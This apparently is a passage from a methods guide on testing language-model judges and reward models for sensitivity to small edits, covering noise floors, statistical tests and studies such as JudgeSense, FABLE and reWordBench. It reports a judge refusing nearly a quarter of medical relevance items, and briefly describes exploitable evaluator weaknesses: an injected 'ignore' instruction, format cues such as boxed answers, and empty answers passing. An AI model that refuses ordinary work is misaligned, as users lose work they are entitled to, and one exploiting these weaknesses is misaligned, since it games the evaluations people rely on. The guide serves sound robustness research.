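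In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent the same prompts twice to 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0. Several judges repeated every verdict on whether a statement was true. When asked to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 67% of the time through one hosting company and 63% through another. In Hassell and colleagues' more tolerant trial, the same model changed 4.0% of its verdicts on reruns. Noise therefore depends on the task, the scale and the definition of a change, so a tester can't use a figure from someone else's study.

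### Removing the noise

A tester who runs the model on their own machine can remove much of the noise by keeping the batch the same, for instance by sending one prompt at a time. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that receives exactly the same requests gives identical output. Sending prompts one at a time is slow for large tests, and the results may still change with a new GPU or software version.

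*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to an online forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt produced 80 different completions with standard software and only one with these kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for the original version and about 34% after developers integrated the kernels into SGLang, a program for serving models. The kernels can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, and found that switching the whole batch to the slower kernels cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* instead checks the output of the requests that need repeatable answers and redoes any part that fails, so the overhead grows with the share of such requests. *CoRun* (2026) keeps fast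 kernels but pads the work to fixed dimensions, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant software.

Storing more digits also reduces run-to-run noise. Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the MATH500 replies diverged with FP32, a 32-bit format, but FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

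Removing the noise may defeat the purpose of testing an evaluator already in use. If the evaluator runs through a hosted service in BF16, its users receive the noisy verdicts, so the tester should measure that system and reserve the repeatable set-up for tracing a shift inside the model.

### Setting a noise floor by reruns

To set a noise floor, the tester reruns each original text unchanged and compares the two outputs the same way they compare an original with its edited version. The reruns need the same model version, settings and parser as the main test, and they should be mixed in with the edited runs. If all the originals ran at night and all the edited versions at noon, a difference in server load would look like an effect of the edit. The tester should switch off any feature that stores replies and returns them to repeated requests, since the stored replies would produce a noise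 floor of zero.

Rerunning the edited texts also helps, because an edit may push a rating close to the boundary between two values, where repeated runs agree less often. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore collect four verdicts per item, two for each version of their prompt.

For an expected rating, the noise floor is the spread of the differences between reruns. Deleting the full stop in the fire example moved the expected rating by 0.10. If 95% of rerun differences lie within 0.04, the edit probably caused the shift. If they range up to 0.15, one pair isn't enough to tell whether the edit had an effect, but an average over many pairs might be. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the noise floor is the share of items whose verdict changes on a rerun.

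Subtracting that share from the flip rate gives a rough estimate of the edit's own effect, but the estimate can be much too low for a noisy judge. If a perfectly repeatable judge passes an item in its original form and fails it after the edit, the two verdicts always differ, reruns never do, and the subtraction gives 100%. A noisy judge might pass the original 60% of the time and the edited version 40%. The two verdicts then differ in 52% of comparisons and reruns of either version differ in 48%, so the subtraction gives 4%, even though the edit reversed the more likely verdict. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from a judge whose verdicts match on less than 90% of reruns.

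### Flip rate, direction and mean shift

Suppose an evaluator passes or fails each of 400 summaries, and the tester deletes a full stop from every one. After the edit, 18 summaries go from pass to fail and 6 go from fail to pass. The flip rate is 24 out of 400, or 6%. Rerunning the evaluator on the unedited summaries changes 10 verdicts, or 2.5%.

The first use of these figures is to test whether the edit changes verdicts more often than a rerun does. Here the edit's flip rate is 3.5 percentage points higher. To test this difference, the tester keeps only the items where either the edit or the rerun flipped the verdict, but not both. If no item flipped both times, that leaves 24 items flipped by the edit and 10 by the rerun. If the edit were no more disruptive than a rerun, each of these 34 items would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about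 2.4% of the time. Any items that flipped both times would be subtracted from both counts, which would make the evidence stronger.

We can also test whether the edit pushes verdicts in one direction. With the edit, 18 summaries flipped from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass, a net loss of 12 passes that lowers the pass rate by 3 percentage points. The *exact McNemar test* uses only these 24 flips. If the edit had no effect on direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 6 or fewer going from fail to pass would be 0.0113. Doubling this to count equally uneven results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.023.

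The McNemar test needs no correction for the noise floor. Reruns produce flips in both directions equally often on average, so noise makes the split more even and doesn't bias it toward either direction. The flip rate can't be interpreted without the noise floor, because noise alone raises it.

Reporting only the flip rate or only the net change can hide a problem. With 12 flips each way, the flip rate would still be 6%, but the net change would be 0 and p would be 1. A team that uses the evaluator for an average pass rate could ignore such an edit, but it would matter to a student whose essay changed from pass to fail. For should-shift edits, counting flips separately by direction also distinguishes expected changes from errors.

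For expected ratings and reward-model scores, the equivalent of the net change is the *mean paired shift*, which is the average of each text's edited score minus its original score. Suppose that over 400 pairs the mean is −0.10 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 / √400 = 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to −0.06. Pairing narrows the interval. If the scores themselves had a standard deviation of 1.0 and the tester compared 400 originals with 400 edited versions of other texts, the standard error would be 0.07. The mean can also hide shifts that cancel, so the tester should also average the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their sign, and compare the result with the same average for reruns.

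### How many items a test needs

The sample size is the number of separate texts, not the number of runs. Ten reruns of 40 texts yield 400 comparisons, but a text near the pass/fail borderline may flip in most of its ten reruns. Two or three such texts could produce all 18 pass-to-fail flips in the example, and the McNemar test would treat those flips as independent. Results from several edits of one text aren't independent either.

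One remedy is to average the runs for each text and then analyse the averages. Another is the *cluster bootstrap*, which Bellibatlu and colleagues use. The software draws texts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and includes all the runs of each text it draws. It then recalculates the result. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Texts can also share a source. The 250 relevance items in *JudgeSense* come from only 50 search topics, so *JudgeSense* also resamples whole topics, and its conclusions hold.

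Small samples give imprecise estimates. If an evaluator passes 8 of 10 items, its true pass rate could plausibly be anything from about 44% to 97%, the limits of the exact 95% interval. A result of 8 or more would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 44%, and a result of 8 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were 97%. For 80 of 100 items the interval is 71% to 87%, and for 800 of 1,000 it is 77% to 82%. Even after 0 flips in 100 pairs, the true flip rate could be as high as 3.6%, which is above the noise floor in the example.

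A tester can calculate in advance the smallest effect a test is likely to detect. The usual formula for this *minimum detectable effect* is 2.8 times the standard error, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% level. In the example with 24 flips, the standard error of the net change is about 1.2 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is 3.4 points. The observed change of 3 points is smaller than that, so although it reached p = 0.023, a second test of the same size would have less than an 80% chance of confirming it. At the same flip rate, detecting a net change of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 500 pairs, and detecting a change of 1 point would take about 4,700.

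Testing more kinds of edit makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 edit types that have no effect and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. *Holm's correction* keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that result and all those with larger p-values count as not significant. If deleting a full stop were one of four edit types tested and its p-value of 0.023 were the smallest, the result would not be significant, because the limit would be 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

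The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, typically to 10%. The k-th smallest of m p-values passes if it is at most 0.10 × k/m, and all smaller ones pass with it. If 0.023 were the third smallest of ten, the limit would be 0.03 and the edit would stay on the list. Testers can use this procedure in a first search for edits that deserve a closer look, and use Holm's correction before claiming that the evaluator has a particular fault.

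### JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* uses most of these methods. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. They took 880 items from human-labelled datasets and wrote five versions of the instruction for each of four tasks. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each item is used with two of the five versions, and its own text stays the same. The instruction pairs are not minimal pairs, since several words change at once.

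The *Judge Sensitivity Score* (JSS) is the share of items on which a judge's verdicts under the two wordings agree. It equals one minus the flip rate. A score of 0.8 means that the wording changed the verdict on one item in five. The main result is the difference

ΔJSS = JSS between wordings − JSS between reruns,

which is negative when rewording costs more agreement than repetition does. The formula has a useful property. If a judge gives label k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability Σ pₖ² or Σ qₖ². Subtracting the average of these two leaves

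ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

This can't be positive, and it is zero only if the wording has no effect. Almost any rewording has some effect, so a significant difference from zero mostly shows that the sample was large. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they think matters in practice.

They tested 25 judges from eight developers. The results below leave out cases in which a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of reruns.

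| Task | Possible verdicts | Items | Judges included | Mean ΔJSS | Loss shown to exceed 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better response | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | No |

Rewording reduced agreement far more for coherence ratings than for the other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge with the largest loss of agreement, repeated every coherence rating on a rerun but changed a third of them after rewording. Much of the gap between tasks comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the mean loss for coherence shrank from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss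 for factual statements. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. However, yes-or-no answers may also hide shifts that a finer scale would reveal, just as the printed rating hid a shift in the fire example.

The last column depends on how one counts judges. Seven of the 25 come from one developer, and models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they may share weaknesses. All four tasks pass the test if every judge counts as independent, but only two pass after grouping by developer. For picking the better response, p was 0.042, above the 0.025 that Holm's correction required. The researchers cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges carry about as much independent information as two. They also disclose that they set both the 0.02 threshold and the 90% rule after seeing some results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed, so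 it is the only finding that doesn't depend on these choices.

Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable. The software around the model affected stability more than model size did. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sends 50 items at a time, its agreement between reruns on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its ΔJSS shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. The judge had become much noisier, so the smaller ΔJSS is not evidence that it had become less sensitive to wording. A test should therefore use the same set-up in which the judge will work.

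Missing verdicts can also distort the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of requests in the relevance task, which uses medical passages about COVID-19. The parser couldn't read many of its other replies, and these failures were almost three times as common under one wording as under the other. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement and leaves refusals out. Part of that judge's apparent sensitivity therefore came from failing to follow the reply format, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence about wording.

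The study also tested no OpenAI models and used only English prompts, and no independent reviewer checked that the 40 pairs of instructions call for the same judgment. If one wording sets a slightly stricter standard, some of the lost agreement is a correct response to that difference.

### Prompts with reversed answers

The current *JudgeSense* replaces a version that its makers withdrew after reviewers found serious faults. One fault is easy to repeat in any test that rewords instructions. Most of the old instructions for factual statements asked whether the text was correct, but one asked whether it contained errors, so the right answer for a true statement changed from "yes" to "no". The scoring software compared the answers without accounting for the change in question, so it recorded a judge that was right both times as contradicting itself.

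The fault was visible in the apparent flip rate, which was nearly the same for every judge. Real sensitivity differs between models, so a constant rate across very different models suggests that the test is producing the flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues have discarded the old figure, and in the new version "yes" always means that the statement is correct. A tester who keeps reversed questions has to translate each answer into its meaning before comparing, and should remember that understanding a reversed question is a separate skill.

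The old version also put the correct answer first in every A-or-B comparison, so a judge that always replied "A" would have looked perfectly accurate and consistent. The new version presents each pair of candidates in both orders, so such a judge is right exactly half the time.

### Why consistency rewards a judge that never varies

Changing the order corrects the accuracy figure but not the consistency score. A judge that always gives the same answer, such as "A", "yes" or "4", gets a JSS of 1.0 because the wording never affects its output. Subtracting the noise floor doesn't help, because reruns also agree perfectly, so ΔJSS is 0, the best possible result.

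Judges that merely favour one answer benefit as well. If a judge says "yes" 95% of the time, two unrelated sets of its verdicts would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This judge has a kappa of only 0.16 despite an observed agreement of 92%, whereas a judge with the same agreement that says "yes" half the time has a kappa of 0.84.

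Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether any high scores came from judges that always gave the same answer. They measured how varied each judge's answers were using entropy, which is 0 bits for a constant answer and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. The lowest entropy for any judge and task was 0.881 bits, roughly that of a 70–30 split, so none of the high scores came from a constant answer. Varied answers can still be wrong, however. On coherence, always answering "4" would match the human rating 34.8% of the time, and the best of the 25 judges matched it only 45.2% of the time.

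Every edit in *JudgeSense* is a should-hold edit, meaning that the judge's output should stay the same. A developer who chose or trained judges on the *JudgeSense* score alone would therefore favour judges that respond to less and less of their input. Adding should-shift pairs, where the output should change, removes that incentive.

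## What tests of evaluators have found

In published tests, language-model evaluators changed some verdicts after edits that should make no difference. The reported rates range from under 1% of verdicts to about half, but they aren't directly comparable because the tests use different rating scales and only some measure the noise floor.

### Typos, slang and missing punctuation

Ryu and colleagues tested judges on FABLE, a set of 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One item describes two employees on a double shift, one of them exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina, with two people's names as the options. A language model wrote a response to each item, and the judge decides whether that response supports option A, option B or neither.

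Software then added five kinds of noise to the responses. Three were typing errors, informal spellings such as "u" for "you", and missing punctuation and capitals. The fourth, "colloquial", combined the informal spellings with particles such as "lah" from other varieties of English. The fifth, "combined", used typing errors, informal spellings and missing punctuation together. The table shows how often each judge's verdict differed between the clean and noisy text, at the setting the researchers consider closest to real user writing.

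| | Punctuation | Typing errors | Informal | Colloquial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words altered | 16% | 27% | 25% | 29% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

Even the mildest kind of edit alters about one word in six, so these edits are not minimal and the results can't show which word or punctuation mark changed a verdict.

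In the two judges that changed most often, flips from "neither" to one of the names far outnumbered the reverse. With typing errors, Llama-3.1-8B flipped from "neither" to a name 240 times and from a name to "neither" only twice. The counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3-8B, 31 and 9 for Gemma-4-12B, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4. Ryu and colleagues call a flip from "neither" to a name fabricated bias. They suggest that a judge needs the whole response to conclude that it favours nobody, but may need only one intact phrase to pick a name.

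Another possible explanation for Llama-3.1-8B's flips is that noise pushes it towards the option it already favours, regardless of the response's content. Under combined noise, 83% of its flips ended at option B, which it chose about twice as often as option A on clean text. Qwen3-8B's flips were divided more evenly between the two options, so this bias doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The imbalance is well supported and is unlikely to be due to a few odd questions. The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions, each combined with 91 pairs of names. Under combined noise, Llama-3.1-8B flipped towards a name more often than towards "neither" on 41 of the 42 questions, and equally often on the other. Three further random versions of the noise gave similar counts. How to interpret the imbalance is less certain, because nobody checked whether the newly chosen name fit the stereotype or whether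 the noisy responses kept their meaning.

### Whether GPT-5.4 reacted to the noise at all

Ryu and colleagues compare each judge's verdict on the noisy text with its single verdict on the clean text. This removes lasting differences between judges, such as a preference for option B, but not a judge's ordinary inconsistency, although they write that it does. A judge that gives varying answers to the same text will still appear to react to the noise. Ryu and colleagues report no reruns of the clean responses for any judge.

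The omission matters least for the three open judges, which always took the most probable token. Variation between reruns also can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B had 240 flips in one direction and 2 in the other, because reruns produce flips in both directions about equally often.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain all of GPT-5.4's flips. Its flip rate stayed near 2% whether the noise altered 16% of the words or 47%, and it flipped in both directions at similar rates, as it would if the noise had no effect. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice at temperature 0 on the same summaries, and it repeated its rating from 1 to 5 only 86% of the time. Their judge wrote out its reasoning first and had five ratings to choose from, so it had more room to vary than FABLE's judge, which printed one of three digits. Without reruns on FABLE,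 the 2% is best read as an upper limit on GPT-5.4's average reaction to this noise. For the same reason, the table doesn't establish that Gemma-4-12B is more robust than GPT-5.4.

### Layout edits and agreement with a target label

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation released in March 2026, seems to give the opposite result for punctuation and spacing. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on three sets of written responses. Persuade contains school students' essays, graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses that the judge labels as harmful or acceptable. The layout edits added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces within lines, or indented lines.

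The harness counts how often a judge's verdict matches a target label. This measure mixes the judge's ordinary errors with its sensitivity to the edit. Suppose a judge gives the target grade to four of ten unedited essays, and adding blank lines changes none of its grades. The harness reports 40%, which looks like a serious weakness, although the flip rate is zero.

The harness also includes a test with unaltered duplicates, which provides a rough baseline. The figures below are averages over the four judges.

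| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered duplicates | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout edits (lowest and highest of three) | 35.0%, 52.5% | 50.0%, 61.7% | 72.5%, 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

On Persuade, two of the three layout edits and the paraphrases scored higher than the unaltered duplicates, so the low scores can't come mainly from the edits. Dev and colleagues describe the scoring of the duplicates in two ways. In one, the software compares the verdicts on identical essays with each other, and in the other, it compares every verdict with the target label. If the first description is right, the judges often gave identical essays different grades, and the noise floor is too high for the layout test to show anything. If the second is right, the judges often missed the target grade before anyone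 edited the essay. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, the layout scores were about 1 to 18 points lower than the scores for the duplicates, which may reflect some real sensitivity to layout.

However, most of the tests use only ten items. A judge that matches the target on 4 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. HarmBench scores such as 53.33% imply 15 items, which narrows the range only a little. Four judges reading the same ten texts also don't provide forty independent observations. For essays, layout edits may not be changes that should leave the judge's verdict the same, since dividing an argument into paragraphs is part of writing it well.

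FABLE gives stronger evidence about sensitivity than the harness does, because it compares each judge with itself on thousands of responses. Removing punctuation and capitals caused the fewest flips in FABLE, partly because it altered the fewest words. But FABLE did not test blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, so it doesn't show that layout is harmless. Dev and colleagues also suggest that typing errors disrupt judges more than changes of meaning do, but none of their tests introduced typing errors. The two sets of results are compatible, and neither shows that layout affects judges more than wording does.

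The harness also includes should-shift tests, which have received less attention. On FORTRESS, GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses so that the correct label reversed, and the judges matched the new label only 50% of the time on average. In AgentHarm, a set of records of AI agents at work, edits added violations to 16 records. Three judges each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test, caught 11. When edits brought 16 records into line with the rubric, three judges each accepted 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12. Both gaps are only three records, which is weak evidence for choosing one judge over another.

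### Reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models from December 2024. Seven of them score each answer with a number, and three are language models that compare two answers. The test items come from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The researchers applied 28 kinds of edit to these items and counted how often each model still preferred the better answer.

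Most of the edits change both answers in the same way. If extra spaces around punctuation make an answer look worse, they do so for both candidates, and the evaluator should still prefer the better one. Testers therefore don't have to decide how far a score may fall when an edit damages an answer's style but not its content.

Accuracy fell for every type of reward model, large and small, in many cases to below the 50% expected from random choice. The largest falls tended to follow the more adversarial edits, such as one that pastes the better answer into the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Typing errors and paraphrases also lowered accuracy substantially. Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so a ranking based on the original benchmark may not identify the best model for slightly different text.

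In the benchmark's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could reduce a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics hadn't changed, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising the box. Some judges have even passed answers with no content.

Accuracy understates how often preferences change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the scores of individual answers even where the preferred answer stayed the same. These changes would matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

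To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For a query q, an answer a with human score s, and a paraphrase a′, training minimises the average of

(R(q, a) − s)² + α (R(q, a) − R(q, a′))².

The first term penalises scores that differ from the human score. The second, weighted by α = 10, penalises a difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. A model that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero, but the first term would penalise it. The table compares a model trained on both terms with one trained in the standard way.

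| Type of item | Standard: original, edited | Trained on paraphrases: original, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The extra training made the model less accurate on original items of all four types, but more accurate on edited items of every type except safety. Because it was less accurate on both original and edited safety items, the smaller drop in accuracy between them was not an improvement. The stability carried over to edits very different from paraphrases, which suggests that the model didn't just learn to recognise paraphrases.

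None of the 28 edits is meant to change which answer is better, so the results, like JudgeSense's, don't show whether the more stable model still responds to a real error. Many of the edits are also large. One misspells 30% of the words, and another swaps neighbouring letters in half of them. The researchers checked the paraphrases only on a small scale.

### Numbers and order in the rubric

A rubric defines each rating, for example "5 = excellent". The number is only a label, so a judge that follows the rubric should perform equally well with "1 = excellent". Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the scale and leaving the rest of the prompt the same. On a five-point scale, a rating of s on the normal scale corresponds to 6 − s on the reversed one, so a summary rated 5 on the first should be rated 1 on the second.

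They tested seven judges on five benchmarks and, as in JudgeSense, compared each judge's agreement across the two versions with its agreement on a plain rerun. These are some of the results for news summaries, with the reversed ratings converted to the normal scale:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
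| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Most of GPT-5.4's disagreements between normal and reversed runs also occur when the normal run is repeated without any edit, while most of Gemma-4-31B's come from the reversal. Without the repeated run, the two models would look equally robust. On a benchmark that uses ratings from 1 to 10, Gemma-4-31B had the highest agreement between normal and reversed runs of all seven judges, but also the largest drop in agreement compared with its own reruns.

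Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 25 of them, the loss was more than 2 percentage points and its 95% interval was entirely above zero. On the summaries, six of the seven judges lost the least agreement in factual consistency with the source and the most in coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check a text against something, but GPT-5.4 is an exception because it lost the most in factual consistency.

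Reversing a scale may also make the judge's task harder, because high numbers usually mean high quality. A judge could interpret the reversed rubric correctly and identify a summary as excellent, but still output 5, which would convert to a rating of 1. Exact agreement counts this error the same as a shift from 5 to 4, so it can't distinguish occasional slips from a consistent bias towards certain numbers. The sizes of the disagreements would help. Kim and colleagues checked whether judges are less consistent on the reversed scale. In a subset of the results for GPT-4o-mini, two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for two normal runs and only 65.0% for a normal and a reversed run. Extra noise on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the loss of agreement.

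The researchers propose running the judge once with the normal scale and once with the reversed scale, then averaging the ratings. Compared with a single normal run, this brought ratings closer to human ones in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise. When the researchers compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 cases. The benefit may therefore come largely from adding a second run, and in some cases from the reversed scale suiting the judge better.

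The order of the rubric can also affect the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats rating with a rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge picks the description that fits best. It places each score in each position equally often to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a number. Across six judges and four datasets, it found a position bias that varied between models. It also found that the order of criteria had an effect when one prompt contained several. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also varied the order of the ratings and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. It recommends listing the highest rating first, using letters or Roman numerals as labels, and including an example answer that deserves full marks. Since position effects vary between models, this advice is worth testing on the judge being used.

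### Differences between judges

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), asked which parts of a prompt affect a judge's marks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities under 27 different prompts. The prompts combined three options for each of three parts:

- the rubric, which was absent, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full marking scheme;
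- information about the usual spread of marks, which was absent, present, or accompanied by a warning that models tend to mark too close to the average;
- the method, which was to give a mark directly, to assess several qualities separately first, or to choose a grade band and then a mark within it.

For each prompt, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the model's marks typically were from the human marks. They estimated how much of the variation in this error came from each part of the prompt. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rubric accounted for 57%. For GPT-5.4, the method accounted for 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the method accounted for 32% and the information about marks for 24%. The other parts had no statistically significant effect.

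These changes to the prompt are much larger than minimal edits. Adding a full marking scheme gives the judge new information, and a good judge might well change its marks in response. The estimates are also imprecise, because each is based on only 27 error figures. The 95% interval is 29% to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash's 57%, and 8% to 60% for GPT-5.4's 35%. A part of the prompt can have a statistically significant effect on one model and not on another even if its true effects on both are similar, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference between models and no reruns.

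At one university in the paper, the best combination of model and prompt had an error of 5.84 marks and the worst 10.94, while giving every essay the average mark would have had an error of 6.95. The best combination used Gemini 3 Flash and the worst used Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap includes differences between the models as well as the prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that they exaggerated the gap by choosing the best and worst combinations after seeing the results on these essays.

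The tests with smaller changes give firmer evidence that sensitivity varies between models. The same typing errors changed 1.2% of Gemma-4-12B's verdicts and 10.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Reversing the scale for news summaries lowered agreement by 3 to 25 points.

A judge's size doesn't reliably predict its stability. The larger and newer judges tended to change fewer verdicts on FABLE, but Qwen3.5-122B lost more agreement than Qwen3.5-27B on four of Kim and colleagues' five benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also found similar drops in small and large reward models. Stability under one kind of edit may not carry over to another. Gemma-4-12B had the lowest flip rates on FABLE, while its larger relative Gemma-4-31B had the largest losses of any open judge when the scale was reversed. Testers therefore need results for the particular judge, task and kind of edit.

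### Whether the model or the scoring rule is sensitive

A score can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Many studies have reported that language models answer test questions less well when the wording of the prompt changes. In one case, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from crude scoring rules. They study models that answer questions, but the same kind of scoring software also processes an evaluator's verdict.

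One common rule for scoring multiple-choice questions takes the most probable of the possible answers as the model's choice, regardless of what the model writes. It does this even if a new prompt has led the model to begin with other words, such as "The answer is". Other rules search the reply for the correct answer and miss synonyms. For questions about stories, the researchers used a word-matching rule that gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years".

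Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the prompt. They scored the answers with the usual rules, where these existed, and also with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with half a point under the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent between prompts, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

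The rules did not fail on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring software recognises equivalent expressions. Rankings there were as consistent when answers were scored by the software as when they were scored by the judge. Crude rules therefore cause the problem, and a careful parser can solve it without a judge.

This remedy relies on a judge, and judges are themselves sensitive to small changes. A judge that marks too many answers as correct could even make a model look more stable than it is. To check for this, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 of the answers. The judge's agreement with the students' majority verdict, corrected for chance, was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 for questions about stories. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Relying on a judge is therefore a minor concern when it compares a short answer with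 a known correct one. The concern is greater for tasks such as rating coherence, which have no correct answer to compare with and for which JudgeSense found the greatest sensitivity to wording.

The students' marks also show some remaining sensitivity to the prompt. On 73% of the questions, the answers were correct under all 12 prompts or incorrect under all 12. On the other 27%, they were right under some prompts and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% as a sign that prompts have minimal effect, but a change on more than a quarter of the questions is hard to call minimal. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, because answers that become wrong under one prompt are offset by others that become right. Some of these changes may be run-to-run noise, which the study didn't measure.

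Crude scoring explains most of the large swings in average accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but not why individual answers change. When a judge's verdict changes after an edit to the text, it helps to read the judge's full reply before attributing the change to the model, because the reply may give the same verdict as before in a form that the parser misread.

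## Finding which stage of the evaluation system reacted

Once a shift exceeds the noise floor, the tester can do much of the work of tracing it without access to the model's layers. If the tester has saved the output of each evaluation step, they can compare the two runs step by step, then put an output from one run into the other and see how the verdict responds.

### Comparing saved products

In the invented log below, deleting the full stop after "12 people" raised the fire summary's stored rating from 4 to 5, although the edit should have made no difference.

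| Saved product | Original run | Edited run | Difference the edit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled prompt | 3,212 characters | 3,211 characters | One character |
| Token list | 742 tokens | 741 tokens | One token |
| Model version and settings | Same | Same | None |
| Written reasoning | "All figures match the article." | "All figures agree with the article." | None |
| Raw verdict | "Score: 4" | "Score: 4/5" | None |
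| Parsed verdict | 4 | 5 | None |
| Average over 100 summaries | 3.90 | 3.91 | None |

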